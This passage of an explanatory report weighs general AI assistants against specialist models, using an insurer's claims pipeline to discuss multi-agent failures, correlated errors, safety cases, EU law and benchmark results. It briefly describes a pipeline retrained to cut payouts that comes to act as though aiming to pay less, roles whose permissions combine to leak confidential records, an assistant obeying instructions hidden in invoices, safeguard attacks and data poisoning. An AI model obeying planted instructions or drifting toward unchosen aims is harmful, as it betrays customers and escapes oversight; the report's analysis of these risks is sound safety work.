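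### How teams of agents fail

Cemri and colleagues (2025) studied such breakdowns in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* According to *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026), they collected more than 1,600 records of agent teams at work, from seven popular frameworks, and identified 14 kinds of failure. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports how often each cause occurred, though it describes a smaller set of just over 200 records. About 42% of the failures came from how people specified the system, such as unclear instructions or badly defined roles. Another 37% came from agents miscommunicating or working at cross purposes, and 21% from missing or inadequate checks of the result.

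These are shares of the failures, so they don't measure how often teams fail. They do suggest that the insurer can't fix its pipeline just by buying a better model for each role, and Cemri and colleagues reached the same conclusion. The mail reader might leave a field blank because the letter was unclear, and the coverage checker might take the blank to mean "no problem". Both would have done roughly what they were told, so someone has to define what a blank means.

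Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, tested when a team of agents does better than a single agent. They gave both the same tools, instructions and overall computing budget. They tested 260 combinations of model, task set and team structure, using six task sets and nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

The results depended heavily on the kind of work. In financial analysis, a team with a coordinating agent succeeded on 63.1% of tasks, against 34.9% for a single agent, because several agents could look into different sources at the same time. In a planning test based on Minecraft, every kind of team did worse than a single agent. Success fell from 56.8% to 17.0% when the agents worked separately and a program simply joined their answers. To make a stone wall, for example, a single agent looked up the recipe, placed the stone and crafted the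 wall. A team assigned separate agents to research the recipe, check the inventory and craft the wall, although only the crafting was necessary.

In an insurance claim, checking coverage and looking for fraud can happen at the same time, but payment has to wait for both. The closest match in the study is probably a set of common office tasks, on which teams ranged from 11% worse than a single agent to 6% better. Extra agents also tended to hurt performance once a single agent succeeded more than 45% of the time, and the insurer's 92% is far above that. The study's statistical model explained only 37% of the variation in results, so this is a rough guide, but it gives the insurer little reason to expect more accurate decisions from a pipeline. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) cites a similar result by Xu and colleagues, in which single agents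 with the same tools and information often matched or beat teams at much lower cost.

If the insurer does use a team, it should have something check the agents' work before combining the results. Kim and colleagues estimate that errors grew by a factor of 17.2 when agents worked separately, but only 4.4 when a coordinator checked their results. These figures measure the extra work that coordination failures created, as estimated from the agents' logs. Teams failed tasks only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as single agents did.

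The study varied how the agents communicated but didn't test whether training each one for its role helps. A team of well-trained specialists might do better than these teams of general models.

### Errors that models share

The four-step calculation assumed that errors are independent, which is unrealistic. A blurred invoice is hard for any model to read, and two copies of the same model will often misread it in the same way.

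Shared errors can make a chain of steps more accurate. If all four roles fail on the same 20 claims out of 1,000, the other 980 come through correctly, and the pipeline is right 98% of the time instead of 92%. But shared errors also weaken the checks. If the checker misses the half of each step's errors that come from shared blind spots and catches half of the rest, it catches only a quarter overall, and the pipeline's accuracy is about 94% instead of 96%. If the checker shares every blind spot, the insurer pays for checks that catch nothing, and accuracy drops back to 92%.

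The effect is much larger when two roles guard against the same danger. Two fraud checks that each miss 2% of forged invoices will together let through about 4 in 10,000 if their misses are independent, but 200 if they miss the same invoices.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often more than 350 models share errors, using two public leaderboards and a résumé-screening task. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Random picks among three wrong answers would match only a third of the time. Some of this agreement may come from the questions, because one wrong answer is often more plausible than the others.

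Suppose, as an invented example, that the insurer's first model gets 100 claims wrong, and a second model that decides the same claims separately gets 40 of those wrong too. If the two models give the same answer on 60% of the claims they both get wrong, 24 errors go unnoticed. The models disagree on the other 76 claims, so a person can review those. If the models' wrong answers were random, only about 13 errors would go unnoticed. The second model is still well worth having, but it lets through nearly twice as many errors as the insurer might expect.

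Letting the two models discuss a claim first could make matters worse. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* also cites research in which pressure to agree during a debate between agents suppressed correct minority views. Having the second model decide before it sees the first one's answer would be safer.

### Whether one model fails everywhere at once

A common argument for using several models is that a company with one model everywhere will fail everywhere at once. This argument clearly has some merit. If a phrase in a letter can fool the mail reader, it may also fool a fraud checker that runs on the same model. If the supplier releases an update that misreads dates, the model will start misreading them in all four roles on the same day.

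But models from different suppliers are less independent than they look. Kim, Garg and colleagues found that models from the same developer, or with the same architecture, shared more of their errors. Larger and more accurate models also had highly correlated errors, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. An insurer that buys the best model from each of four suppliers may therefore find that they make many of the same mistakes, and the problem could grow as models improve.

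Using four specialists doesn't necessarily help either, because their mistakes may not be independent. If they are adapters on one base model, a weakness in that model can appear in all of them. Fine-tuning may correct the weakness in one role, but the insurer shouldn't count on that unless it has tested the specialists on the same difficult cases and compared their mistakes.

The same issue arises between companies. Suppose each of three insurers wrongly flags 2% of honest customers. If their errors are independent, all three would flag about 8 honest customers in a million. If they rely on the same fraud model, they could all flag the same 20,000 in a million, and those people might be unable to get insurance anywhere. Each insurer's error rate would be 2% in either case.

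The most independent check on a language model may be ordinary code or a person. A few lines of code can add up the items on an invoice and compare the sum with the total, and they won't share a language model's mistakes. An employee also has different weaknesses from a model, although that helps less if the employee reads only the model's summary and not the original letter.

### Aims that arise from the whole pipeline

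The insurer's four roles show how a pipeline could come to work toward something that nobody chose, a possibility that Drexler allowed for.

Suppose the mail reader has to summarize each letter in 100 words. Its summaries of long, confusing letters leave out important details, so the coverage checker rejects more of those claims for lack of evidence. Every three months, the insurer retrains its fraud checker on past decisions and treats rejected claims as suspicious. The fraud checker learns to give higher fraud scores to people who write confusing letters, which leads to more rejections and more such examples in the next round of training. The pipeline turns away more of these people after each round, even though no role was designed to do this.

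That is harmful, but it isn't yet much like pursuing a goal. One way to tell the difference is to block the behavior and see what happens. If rejections return to normal after the insurer allows 300-word summaries and removes the bad examples from the training data, the pattern was a side effect.

The result could be different if the insurer retrained all four roles every month to reduce total payouts. Once the summaries had improved, training would favor any other change that saved money. The coverage checker might read exclusions more strictly, or the fraud checker might raise its scores. If the insurer corrected one role, another could make up the difference. The pipeline would then behave as though it aimed to pay less, even if no role's instructions mentioned payouts and no role could lower them much by itself. The insurer could avoid this by scoring each role only on its own job, for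 example by checking whether a summary includes the facts an experienced employee would want.

*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) considers a larger version of the problem. Tomašev and colleagues argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most of what people can, might first appear in a group of agents with complementary skills, none of which is an AGI on its own. They call this "patchwork AGI" and point out that safety research has mostly examined individual systems. They propose keeping such agents in controlled markets, where rules govern their dealings with each other and people can audit what they do.

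The paper offers a hypothesis rather than an experiment, and it is mainly about what a group of agents could do. A group with broad abilities wouldn't necessarily have broad aims. The insurer's pipeline is also very different from the kind of group the paper describes, because four roles in a fixed order can't recruit a fifth or give themselves a new task. That would change if the payer could hire a repair firm's agent, which could call on agents from other companies. Many more agents would then be involved in the claim, but the insurer's table of permissions would still list four roles.

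Permissions can combine in unexpected ways even inside the original pipeline. Suppose the insurer lets the mail reader answer customers and lets the fraud checker add a written explanation to its score. The mail reader can't open the confidential investigation records that the fraud checker reads, and the fraud checker can't contact anyone outside the company. But if the explanation includes details of an investigation and the mail reader copies it into a reply, those details leave the company without either role exceeding its permissions. The insurer can prevent this by having the fraud checker return only a number, as in the original table, but it would find the problem only by following information from one role to the next.

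## Whether a narrower system is easier to test and certify

Safety engineers look for problems before a system goes into use. Their methods date from about 1950, when engineers worked on spaceflight and military systems, and have since been extended to software and self-driving cars. These methods suit a system with one known job much better than one that may get any request.

### How engineers make a safety case

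In many industries, a company must present a safety case before a regulator approves its system. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) defines a safety case as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a specific use in a defined operating environment. For a self-driving car, the environment includes road layout, speed limits and weather. A humanoid robot would need one safety case for a care home, where it must limit the force it uses on frail people, and another for a factory, where maintenance workers must be able to switch off its autonomy before they start work.

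Engineers list the hazards, meaning situations that could lead to harm, and look for the faults that could cause them. One method uses prompts such as "omission" and "too much". The insurer could apply four of these prompts to its fraud checker, whose stated use might be scoring English-language home-insurance claims of up to $5,000.

| Prompt | What could go wrong | Possible control |
|---|---|---|
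| Omission | The model returns no score | Software sends the claim to a person after 30 seconds |
| Commission | The model scores a claim outside its stated use, such as one from a business | Software rejects other types of claim |
| Too much | An honest customer gets a high score | A person reviews every score above 80 |
| Other than | The score belongs to another customer's claim | Software compares the claim numbers |

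A system can also do harm when nothing has failed, for example when a model accurately reproduces unfair past decisions. Engineers therefore examine what the system is meant to do as well as how it could fail.

The insurer then needs evidence. Suppose it wants to show that the checker wrongly flags fewer than 1% of honest customers. If the true rate were 1%, the chance of testing 300 honest claims without a single wrong flag would be:

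0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049

300 tests with no wrong flags would support the claim at the usual 95% confidence level. A limit of one in a million, which McDermid and colleagues give as a possible target for unsafe failures, would take about 3 million tests. The calculation is valid only if the insurance claims used in testing resemble those the checker will process in use, so the insurer has to write down the operating conditions.

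### Why a general assistant fits badly

A general assistant has no single use to specify, and the insurer can't draw a representative sample of the requests it will receive without knowing what employees will ask next month. McDermid and colleagues describe a similar difficulty with a far simpler product, an electric motor for cars. A manufacturer might fit one motor to each wheel or only one at the back, and analyzing every possible arrangement is harder than analyzing one specific car.

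Developers of general models mostly test what the models can do and how easily people can get around their safeguards. McDermid and colleagues note that attacks on these safeguards can succeed in tens of percent of attempts, which seems very far from one in a million. But they add that the acceptable rate depends on the use. For example, an attack that makes a model write instructions for a weapon has no effect in a system whose software accepts only a number from 0 to 100 as the model's output.

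A general assistant that the insurer has restricted to scoring claims also has a stated use, so the insurer could write a safety case for it with the same table. The evidence would be harder to collect, because an assistant that reads invoices might obey an instruction hidden in one, and the insurer would have to test for that. The insurer wouldn't need that test for a small model whose only input is 30 figures from a claim form.

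### The argument for specialization and written specifications

El-Mhamdi, Hoang and Tighanimine (2025) argue more broadly for narrow systems in *A case for specialisation in non-human entities*. They call a system general if outside users can ask it to do many tasks, and specialized if it offers only a few, however complicated it is inside. The role-restricted assistant is specialized by that definition.

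One argument that narrower systems are easier to test comes from software engineering. If each part of a system has a precisely defined job, engineers can test that part separately, sometimes prove it correct, and give it only the access it needs. An example is SHA-256, a function that turns any file into a short digital fingerprint. Because it does only this, researchers have been able to study it thoroughly for decades, and almost all complex software now relies on it.

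El-Mhamdi and colleagues also want developers to write specifications, which state precisely what a part does well and what it can't do safely. Modern programming languages can check some specifications before a program runs, for example by rejecting a program that gives a customer's name to a payment function that expects an amount. Learned models are poorly suited to such checks. They suggest that this may be why people call the bugs in generative AI "hallucinations".

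Another argument for narrow models is that general models learn from huge, varied collections of web text, in which malicious or private material is harder to find and remove. Restricting a general model's role or fine-tuning it doesn't change what it has already learned from, so this argument favors only specialists trained from scratch on carefully chosen data.

El-Mhamdi and colleagues accept that many tasks are extremely hard to specify. The insurer can require a score from 0 to 100, but it can't fully define what makes a claim suspicious, and people may disagree about which signs are fair to use. For such tasks, they recommend specifying who decides and how, much as a constitution sets out how a country makes its criminal law. The insurer might let claims staff, auditors and customers' representatives vote on which signs the model may consider. The paper draws on existing research and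 includes no experiment comparing specialized systems with general ones.

### Whether EU law restricts specialists more

El-Mhamdi and colleagues complain that lobbying by developers of large models led the EU's AI Act to restrict some specialized models more than general ones. They compare this to giving a general practitioner more freedom than an ophthalmologist to operate on eyes.

The Act's structure gives the complaint some basis. The Act regulates AI systems by the risks they pose and general-purpose models by their capabilities, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026. A system's risk category depends largely on its intended purpose, meaning the use its provider describes in instructions, advertising and technical documents. A system for judging people's creditworthiness is "high-risk", the strictest category short of a ban, but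 a general model that could do the same job isn't automatically high-risk.

In late 2026, however, the EU can already enforce its duties for developers of general models, while the main high-risk requirements don't yet apply. Those duties began in August 2025. The EU's AI Office gained the power to enforce them on August 2, 2026, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026), although models released before August 2025 generally have another year to comply. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the high-risk requirements until December 2, 2027 for uses such as credit scoring, and until August 2, 2028 for AI in certain regulated products, partly because technical standards were delayed. Only one had appeared by October 2026, so a company that wants to certify a specialist early has little official guidance to follow.

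General systems may also have to meet the high-risk requirements. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a system counts as high-risk if its provider presents it as broadly useful and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses. Excluding those uses in the terms of service isn't enough if the advertising promotes them. A company that repurposes a general system for a high-risk use can also become subject to the provider's obligations. But the guidelines are a draft, and even the final version won't be binding.

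The complaint is therefore out of date under the current rules, though part of it could become true again in December 2027. A developer that carefully excludes high-risk uses could avoid the requirements for those uses, while companies that build specialized products on its model would have to meet them.

The insurer's fraud checker may not be high-risk. For insurance, the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) list only risk assessment and pricing for life and health policies. The law firm William Fry concludes that systems used solely for claims management fall outside the high-risk category. If a health insurer combined pricing and fraud detection in one system, the whole system would be high-risk, but a separate fraud system with its own purpose could fall outside the category. Because the category depends on purpose, a general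 model restricted to the fraud role could presumably fall outside it too.

### One assistant or forty models to test

A company that replaces one general assistant with 40 specialist models has 40 models to examine. Researchers can study a single model in depth, and when they find a fault, the developer can fix it for every job at once. Thousands of customers benefit from that work, whereas few people outside an insurer will examine its fraud model.

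But each of the 40 jobs still needs its own test, because a safety case covers a particular use. Suppose testing one job takes five working days. One assistant in 40 jobs then needs 200 days of testing. Forty fine-tuned specialists need the same tests, plus perhaps five days each to check whether fine-tuning weakened their refusals, for a total of 400 days. The specialists double the work in this example, which is a real burden but much less than a 40-fold increase.

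Updates can reverse the advantage. When the supplier replaces the assistant, the insurer has to repeat all 200 days of tests, and a correction that helps one job may harm another. Retraining the fraud specialist requires only 10 days of tests, because the other 39 models don't change. Testing three new versions of the assistant a year would take 600 days, compared with 400 days if the insurer retrained every specialist once, or 1,600 if it retrained them all every three months.

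An insurer can find some of the changes quickly by running the old and new versions on the same past requests. Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, a proposed framework for deciding how much computing power and checking each request deserves, measure the difference like this:

D = Pr[g_old(x) ≠ g_new(x)]

Here x is a request and g is the outcome a version selects, such as answering or escalating. If 30 of 1,000 old claims get a different outcome under the new version, D is 3%, and staff can inspect those 30. D misses changes in an answer's content when the outcome type stays the same, so the insurer still has to test accuracy separately.

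### What Waymo's record leaves out

Waymo's driverless cars, one of Marcus's examples of dependable narrow AI, show how much evidence a company can collect about a system with one job. In Waymo's own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles through June, which Fortune reported in November 2026, the cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. A similar figure for a general assistant would be hard to interpret, because no unit like the mile applies to all of its jobs.

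On November 11, California barred Waymo's cars from freeways after several entered a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo says no collisions or injuries resulted. The 82% figure counts only injury crashes, so if Waymo is right, these incidents would not have worsened it even if they had happened during the period it covers.

An average is also a poor measure of performance in rare conditions. If one mile in 100,000 passes a construction closure, 270 million miles would include only 2,700 such miles. The cars could handle all of them badly and still have an excellent overall record. A safety case for freeway driving needs separate evidence about closures, including how the car recognizes one and what it does next.

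Stated operating conditions made it easier to respond to a fault. California could withdraw permission for freeways while the self-driving cars kept carrying passengers on city streets. A company would first have to work out which of a general assistant's many jobs a fault affected.

The insurer's fraud checker could face a problem like the construction closure. After a flood, 3,000 claims might arrive in a week, many with similar photographs and invoices from the same repair firm. In an ordinary month, that pattern would suggest a fraud ring, so a checker that had passed all its tests could flag hundreds of honest families.

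### Bounded specialization

Abbas and colleagues warn that a specialist can be excellent at the kind of work it was built for and "brittle just outside it". They recommend "bounded specialization", in which a company defines where it trusts the specialist, monitors for changes in the incoming work, and keeps a way to escalate problems.

The insurer could use its checker only for English-language home claims of up to $5,000 whose types appeared in the tests. It could also stop automatic scoring if the share of flagged claims rose from 3% to 9% in a week, or if claims from one postcode tripled. Investigators would then handle the affected claims until the insurer had tested the checker on flood claims.

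Unusual claims also arrive in ordinary weeks, so the insurer needs a way to tell when the model is unsure. If u(x) is an uncertainty score for claim x and τ is the highest uncertainty the insurer accepts, two numbers describe the result:

coverage = Pr[u(x) ≤ τ]

selective risk = average loss on claims where u(x) ≤ τ

Suppose the checker would get 40 of 1,000 claims wrong, and each error counts as a loss of 1. The insurer escalates the 200 most uncertain claims, which include 32 of the errors. The checker handles the other 800, so coverage is 80%. Those claims contain 8 errors, so the selective risk is 1%, compared with 4% if nothing were escalated. If the uncertainty scores were no better than chance, the remaining 800 claims would contain about 32 errors and the risk would still be about 4%.

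Abbas and colleagues acknowledge that uncertainty scores can fail when conditions change. After a flood, the checker might report high confidence but be wrong about most of the claims it flags. The insurer should therefore rely first on limits that ordinary software can check, such as the size and type of a claim and the number of claims per week.

An average error rate can also hide a much higher rate in one group. A checker that wrongly flags 1% of all honest customers might flag 6% of those whose English is poor, so Abbas and colleagues want limits on serious failures to hold for each affected group. They also warn that human reviewers have limited attention and tend to trust automated suggestions too much. Their paper is conceptual and doesn't measure how much harm bounded specialization would prevent.

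Where the insurer escalates difficult claims also affects certification. If it sends them to a general assistant, its safety case must also cover how the assistant handles those claims, for which the insurer has the least evidence.

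## How specialization affects capability

An insurer that escalates its hardest claims to a general assistant assumes that the assistant will handle them better than its specialist model would. Capability affects safety as well as quality, because a fraud checker with modest goals and tight permissions still harms people if it is often wrong. In theory, either kind of model could be more capable. Broad training lets a model apply what it learns from one task to another, while narrow training lets it use all of its limited capacity for one job.

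### Stein's paradox

One argument for learning many things together rests on the statistician Charles Stein's 1955 discovery that estimating three or more quantities together can be more accurate overall than estimating each from its own data alone. El-Mhamdi and colleagues, who favor specialization, suggest that this result may help explain why models improve when developers train them on all sorts of text.

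Perreault (2018), in *Stein's paradox and batting averages*, explains the result with a famous example by Bradley Efron and Carl Morris. Early in the 1970 baseball season, 18 players had each batted 45 times. The obvious forecast of a player's batting average for the rest of the season is his average so far. Efron and Morris instead pulled every player toward the group's average of 0.265:

forecast = 0.265 + 0.212 × (player's average − 0.265)

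Roberto Clemente had the best average, 0.400, so his forecast is 0.265 + 0.212 × 0.135, or about 0.294. For 16 of the 18 players, the adjusted forecast was closer to the later result than the early average was. This makes sense for baseball, since a player leading after 45 attempts has probably been lucky as well as good.

The paradox is that the quantities don't need to have anything to do with each other. Vassend, Sober and Fitelson, in *The Philosophical Significance of Stein's Paradox*, give a version for three independent measurements with normally distributed errors of the same known variance σ². It pulls each measurement toward zero:

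estimate = measurement × (1 − σ² / (x₁² + x₂² + x₃²))

If the measurements are 1, 2 and 3 and the variance is 1, the multiplier is 1 − 1/14, or about 0.93, and the estimates are 0.93, 1.86 and 2.79. The adjustment lowers the average total squared error from 3 to about 2.92 if the true values are 1, 2 and 3, and to 2 if all three are zero. It lowers the average error whatever the true values are, but often only slightly.

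This argument for general AI has large gaps. The guarantee covers only the total error, so any single estimate can get worse. An insurer that cares only about fraud scores has no assurance that training on cookery and case law will improve them. The theorem is also about estimating averages, so applying it to a network that reads letters is an analogy. El-Mhamdi and colleagues add that it ignores the computation required and assumes that all the data is safe to learn from. If someone plants false examples in one source, a model that learns from every source can make errors in all its tasks.

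Perreault also notes that the pull toward the group should weaken as the data on each player grows. The same logic suggests that a model should rely mostly on the insurer's own records for a type of claim that appears thousands of times, and mostly on general knowledge for one that appears five times. Fine-tuning does something similar, since the base model supplies the general knowledge and the old claims adjust it. Stein's paradox is therefore a better argument against training a specialist from scratch than against having specialists. The parity puzzle supports the same conclusion, because its networks learned the combined question only when they also trained on simpler ones.

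### The argument for specialization

Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, including neural network pioneer Yann LeCun, argue in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) that AI developers should stop aiming for generality. They propose instead building an AI that can learn to outperform people at any task people do, as well as learn useful tasks that people can't do. They would measure its progress by how fast it learns new skills rather than by how many it already has.

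The mathematical argument for specialization starts from the "No Free Lunch" theorem, by which no single learning method works best for every problem. A method does well on some problems because its assumptions fit them. Resources are also finite, so a system that spreads its training over more tasks has less for each. Tasks can also interfere with each other, an effect called negative transfer. For example, training on letters to customers might reward a reassuring tone while training on fraud reports rewards suspicion, which could push some of the same weights in opposite directions.

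Goldfeder and colleagues' main example is AlphaFold. They think an AI asked to fold both proteins and laundry is highly unlikely to beat a protein specialist at folding proteins.

This is hard to reconcile with the fact that the leading language models are general. OpenAI even merged its separate coding model into the general GPT-5.4. The No Free Lunch theorem doesn't rule this out, because it covers every possible problem, including patternless ones that nobody would want to solve. The jobs companies give language models have a lot in common. For example, reading a medical report, an insurance policy or a plumber's invoice takes grammar, arithmetic and some idea of what people usually mean. Goldfeder and colleagues accept that training on several tasks together can help when the tasks share structure like this.

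The argument from finite resources also assumes that the systems have equal resources, but real systems' resources are very unequal. Suppose one developer uses one unit of training to build a claims specialist, all of it on claims. Another uses 1,000 units to build a general model, and only 1% of that training is useful for claims. The general model still gets 10 units of useful training, so it could be better at claims than the specialist.

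Many large models send each piece of text through only a few of their internal "expert" blocks. Goldfeder and colleagues see this as specialization inside a general model, and they may be right about why the design works. But a company that buys such a model still has one general assistant. If the success of general models also counts as evidence for specialization, it is hard to see what result would count against specialization.

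### Chess

The case for specialists is strongest for tasks that share little with ordinary language. *When Smaller Models Win* (Rosenblat, 2026) points out that general language models have often made illegal chess moves, while Stockfish, a chess program that runs on home computers, is much stronger than any human player.

Rosenblat also trained a language model with 15 million weights on chess, using a Mac mini, and it predicted a human player's next move 27% of the time. No general model took the same test, so we can't tell whether the specialist was better. The article recommends making specialists with adapters, which reduce the risk of a model forgetting its other skills, but it doesn't test any. It also cites specialists with 4 billion weights that beat much larger general models at narrow tasks. One outperformed Claude Sonnet 4.5 on some tests of web research, and another outperformed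 the GPT-5 models at negotiating a salary or a purchase.

In a more informative chess experiment, researchers at Princeton joined a network from the chess engine Leela Chess Zero to a small general language model. The language model reads the network's analysis of a position, picks a move and explains it. The combined model, Queen, has 4 billion weights. According to Novaknown's *Princeton's Grandmaster Chess 'Language Model' Rates 514 Elo* (2026), the chess network alone has an Elo rating of 2987 and Queen has 2697. Without the chess network, the language model has a rating of 514, and it lost all 32 of its games.

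Almost all of Queen's chess skill therefore came from the specialist part. Queen is still 290 points below the network, so it would be expected to score only about 16% in games against it, but Queen can give its reasons in words, which the network can't.

### Medicine and law

Insurance work is closer to medicine and law than to chess, because it is mostly reading and judging text. In medicine, specialist models usually outperform the models they were built from. *Medical Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2026) reports that MedGemma-4B scored about 17% higher than its base model and BioMed-R1-8B about 20% higher (4B and 8B are the models' sizes in billions of weights). *Medmarks* (2026) found that medical fine-tuning improved scores on most of its datasets.

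A newer general model can erase a specialist model's lead. In *Medical Reasoning with Large Language Models*, Qwen3-8B had the highest average score without any medical tuning. In *Medmarks*, a medical model scored slightly lower than the newer general model Qwen3 30B-A3B on one set of questions (0.552 to 0.559) but higher on open-ended ones (0.476 to 0.413).

Three other sources compare specialist models with general models they were not built from. *LiveMedBench* (2026) tested 38 models on clinical cases and was designed to exclude material the models had seen in training. *PsychiatryBench* (2025) covers diagnosis, treatment and other psychiatric tasks. LawNext's *Thomson Reuters Says Its Homegrown AI Model Now Rivals the Frontier Labs* (2026) gives scores that Thomson Reuters reported for its own legal model, Thomson.

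| Task | Specialist | Score | General model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical cases | MedGemma 27B | 5.9% | Qwen3-14B | 15.4% |
| Psychiatry, average | MedGemma | 78.5% | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80.2% |
| Psychiatry, management plans | MedGemma | 81.7% | Best general models | About 96% |
| Legal reasoning (LegalBench) | Thomson-1-Large | 0.823 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.843 |
| Hard legal problems (PrBench) | Thomson-1-Large | 0.352 | GPT-5.5 | 0.333 |
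| Long legal tasks for agents | Thomson-1-Large | 0.857 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.869 |

The best model on the clinical cases in *LiveMedBench* was also a general one, GPT-5.2, which scored 39.2%. The paper says medical models use their size efficiently, because MedGemma 27B came close to the 6.4% scored by Google's general model Gemini 2.5 Flash. That is doubtful, since a general model about half MedGemma's size scored far higher in the same table.

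Specialist models sometimes perform about as well as general ones. *CareMedEval dataset* (2025) tested how well models judge the strengths and flaws of biomedical articles. Several medical models did no better than their general counterparts, and only one pair differed by more than chance could explain.

The legal results are close, and the last one is easy to misread. It comes from a test made by Harvey, a legal AI company. Harvey (2026) reported that Opus 4.8 scored only 10.4% on this test, while Thomson Reuters' comparison gave the same model 0.869. Harvey counts a task as complete only if the work meets every requirement, so Thomson Reuters must have used a looser measure, perhaps the share of requirements met. If each task had 16 independent requirements, a model that met 87% of requirements would complete only about one task in ten. A lawyer would therefore have to correct most of the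 work from either model.

### Companies that customized their models

Before Thomson Reuters had a specialist this strong, it tried commercial models and simple adapters, Lorica (2026) reports in *What I learned from companies training their own models*. The adapters improved performance on the tasks the company trained them for, but the models got worse at others. Adapters may reduce forgetting, as Rosenblat writes, but they evidently don't always prevent it.

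Thomson Reuters (2026) considers instruction following one of the abilities that specialization is most likely to damage. This damage is serious in legal work, because a lawyer has to apply the law while following a client's instructions on format, jurisdiction and exclusions. A claims model could become better at spotting forged invoices but worse at following an instruction to ignore claims from before 2024.

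Thomson Reuters then customized a model much more deeply, by continuing the pretraining of Qwen 3.5, an open general model, on 200 billion tokens. Developers who do this usually mix in general text so that the model keeps its other abilities. The company then trained the model to use its legal search tools. It also had more than 3,000 legal and tax experts, as well as tests that could show whether the model was getting better at law but worse at other tasks.

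This worked, by Thomson Reuters' own figures. The company's *Thomson technical report* gives the large Thomson model an average of 0.785 across a broad set of tests, compared with 0.730 for the Qwen 3.5 model with 397 billion weights and 0.795 for Opus 4.8. The large Thomson model also scored 0.914 on instruction following, ahead of Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5. But GPT-5.5 ran without its reasoning mode in the broad comparison, which probably lowered its score.

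Thomson is also a rather broad specialist. *Custom Models for Law, News, and Finance* notes that Thomson's training data includes news, business, tax and finance, and that Harvey's own legal model, Tenet, is narrower. This breadth weakens the case for treating Thomson as a specialist when assessing safety. The company got a better legal model by deliberately preserving general abilities, so it gave up much of the protection that a narrower model might have provided.

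Much of the improvement in Thomson Reuters' legal assistant, CoCounsel, came before the company trained its own model, Thomson. CoCounsel used to complete about 25% of the tasks in an internal test on the first attempt. In an interview in *Thomson 1* (Bronsdon, 2026), the company's chief technology officer, Joel Hron, said the figure rose above 70% after engineers rebuilt the agent and its tools. Thomson now handles only 5% to 10% of CoCounsel's model use, mainly reviewing large collections of documents. General models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google still do much of the rest.

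C3 AI, which sells software for building business applications, had a harder problem because its programming system is proprietary and general models had never seen it in their training data. In the company's own results, reported by Lorica, only 11% of answers passed an internal coding test when the model used retrieval, a method in which software looks up relevant documentation and adds it to the model's instructions. With agents and tools, frontier models reached about 60%, but each response took roughly two minutes.

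C3 AI then fine-tuned its own model, Narwhal, for coding and customer support. The 11% and 60% figures come from other approaches, so they don't measure how much the fine-tuning added, but they do suggest that a model can have the right document and still fail to use it correctly. The company has repeated its training process across five generations as stronger open models appeared. This fits the medical results, since a specialist keeps its lead only if someone keeps rebuilding it.

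At both companies, the largest documented gains came from giving models better tools. An insurer unhappy with a general assistant's accuracy should probably try better tools before training a specialist, but every added tool also expands what the assistant can access.

### A claim that is both medical and legal

Average scores can hide the insurance claims a specialist handles worst. Suppose a customer slips on a floor wet from a burst pipe, needs back surgery and claims under an accident policy. A scan from before the fall shows a worn spinal disc. The policy excludes a condition only if it existed before the accident *and* the customer had treatment for it in the previous 12 months. She had no treatment in that period, so the exclusion doesn't apply.

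The insurer might divide this claim between a medical model and a coverage model. The medical model correctly reports from the scan that the disc was worn before the fall. The coverage model receives "pre-existing condition: yes" and rejects the claim. Neither has made an obvious mistake in its own field, but the decision is wrong because neither model checked about treatment. A system has to understand the policy to identify which medical facts matter, so a general assistant that reads the policy and the medical records together is more likely to catch the omission.

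The claim is also unusual. If 400 of the insurer's 20,000 old claims mention a worn disc, and staff correctly rejected 390 of them because the customers had recently had treatment, a specialist could learn to reject any claim that mentions a worn disc. That rule would give the right answer for 97.5% of those old claims but the wrong one for this customer. General medical knowledge would help, because many people have worn discs without pain or treatment. A specialist fine-tuned from a general model may still have that knowledge, but training on the old claims would do little to teach the model to apply it.

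The evidence is mixed on whether specialists do worse with such cases. In *PsychiatryBench*, MedGemma scored 87.4% on knowledge-based multiple-choice questions but fell well behind the best general models on management plans and on questions that build on each other. This is consistent with a model that recalls facts well but has trouble combining them. In *Medmarks*, however, the medical model did better on open-ended questions than the general model it was compared with, so the insurer would have to test its own models on claims like this one.

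A specialist may also fail to detect that a question is outside its field. A fraud checker that must return a number from 0 to 100 will score an insurance claim even if the dispute is about the policy's wording. Mini-Enedina, a shaft-analysis model, produced obvious nonsense when asked about literature. A fine-tuned medical model asked whether the insurance claim is payable is more likely to give a fluent, plausible answer that contains a legal error.

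General assistants make such errors too. Hron distinguishes invented court cases from subtler mistakes, such as applying a real ruling too broadly. CoCounsel relies heavily on general models. A general assistant has some information on nearly every subject, which might make it less likely than a specialist to escalate a question. There is little direct evidence about which kind of model is better at detecting when a question is beyond its ability.

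The insurer could combine general and specialist models. In *Why Specialist Models Still Matter*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) built a medical system in which general models work with specialist models that each analyze a particular kind of data. The system looks for conflicts between their findings and calls in a clinician when it is too uncertain. On three real clinical decision tasks, the combination did significantly better than either kind of model alone.

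To handle the injured customer's claim, a general assistant could read the policy, use the medical model to assess whether the fall could have caused the damage, and check her records for earlier treatment. If the findings conflicted, it would send the claim to a person. But it would need access to both the policy and her medical history, and the insurer had split the work into separate roles partly to avoid giving any one system that much access.

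## How specialization affects cost

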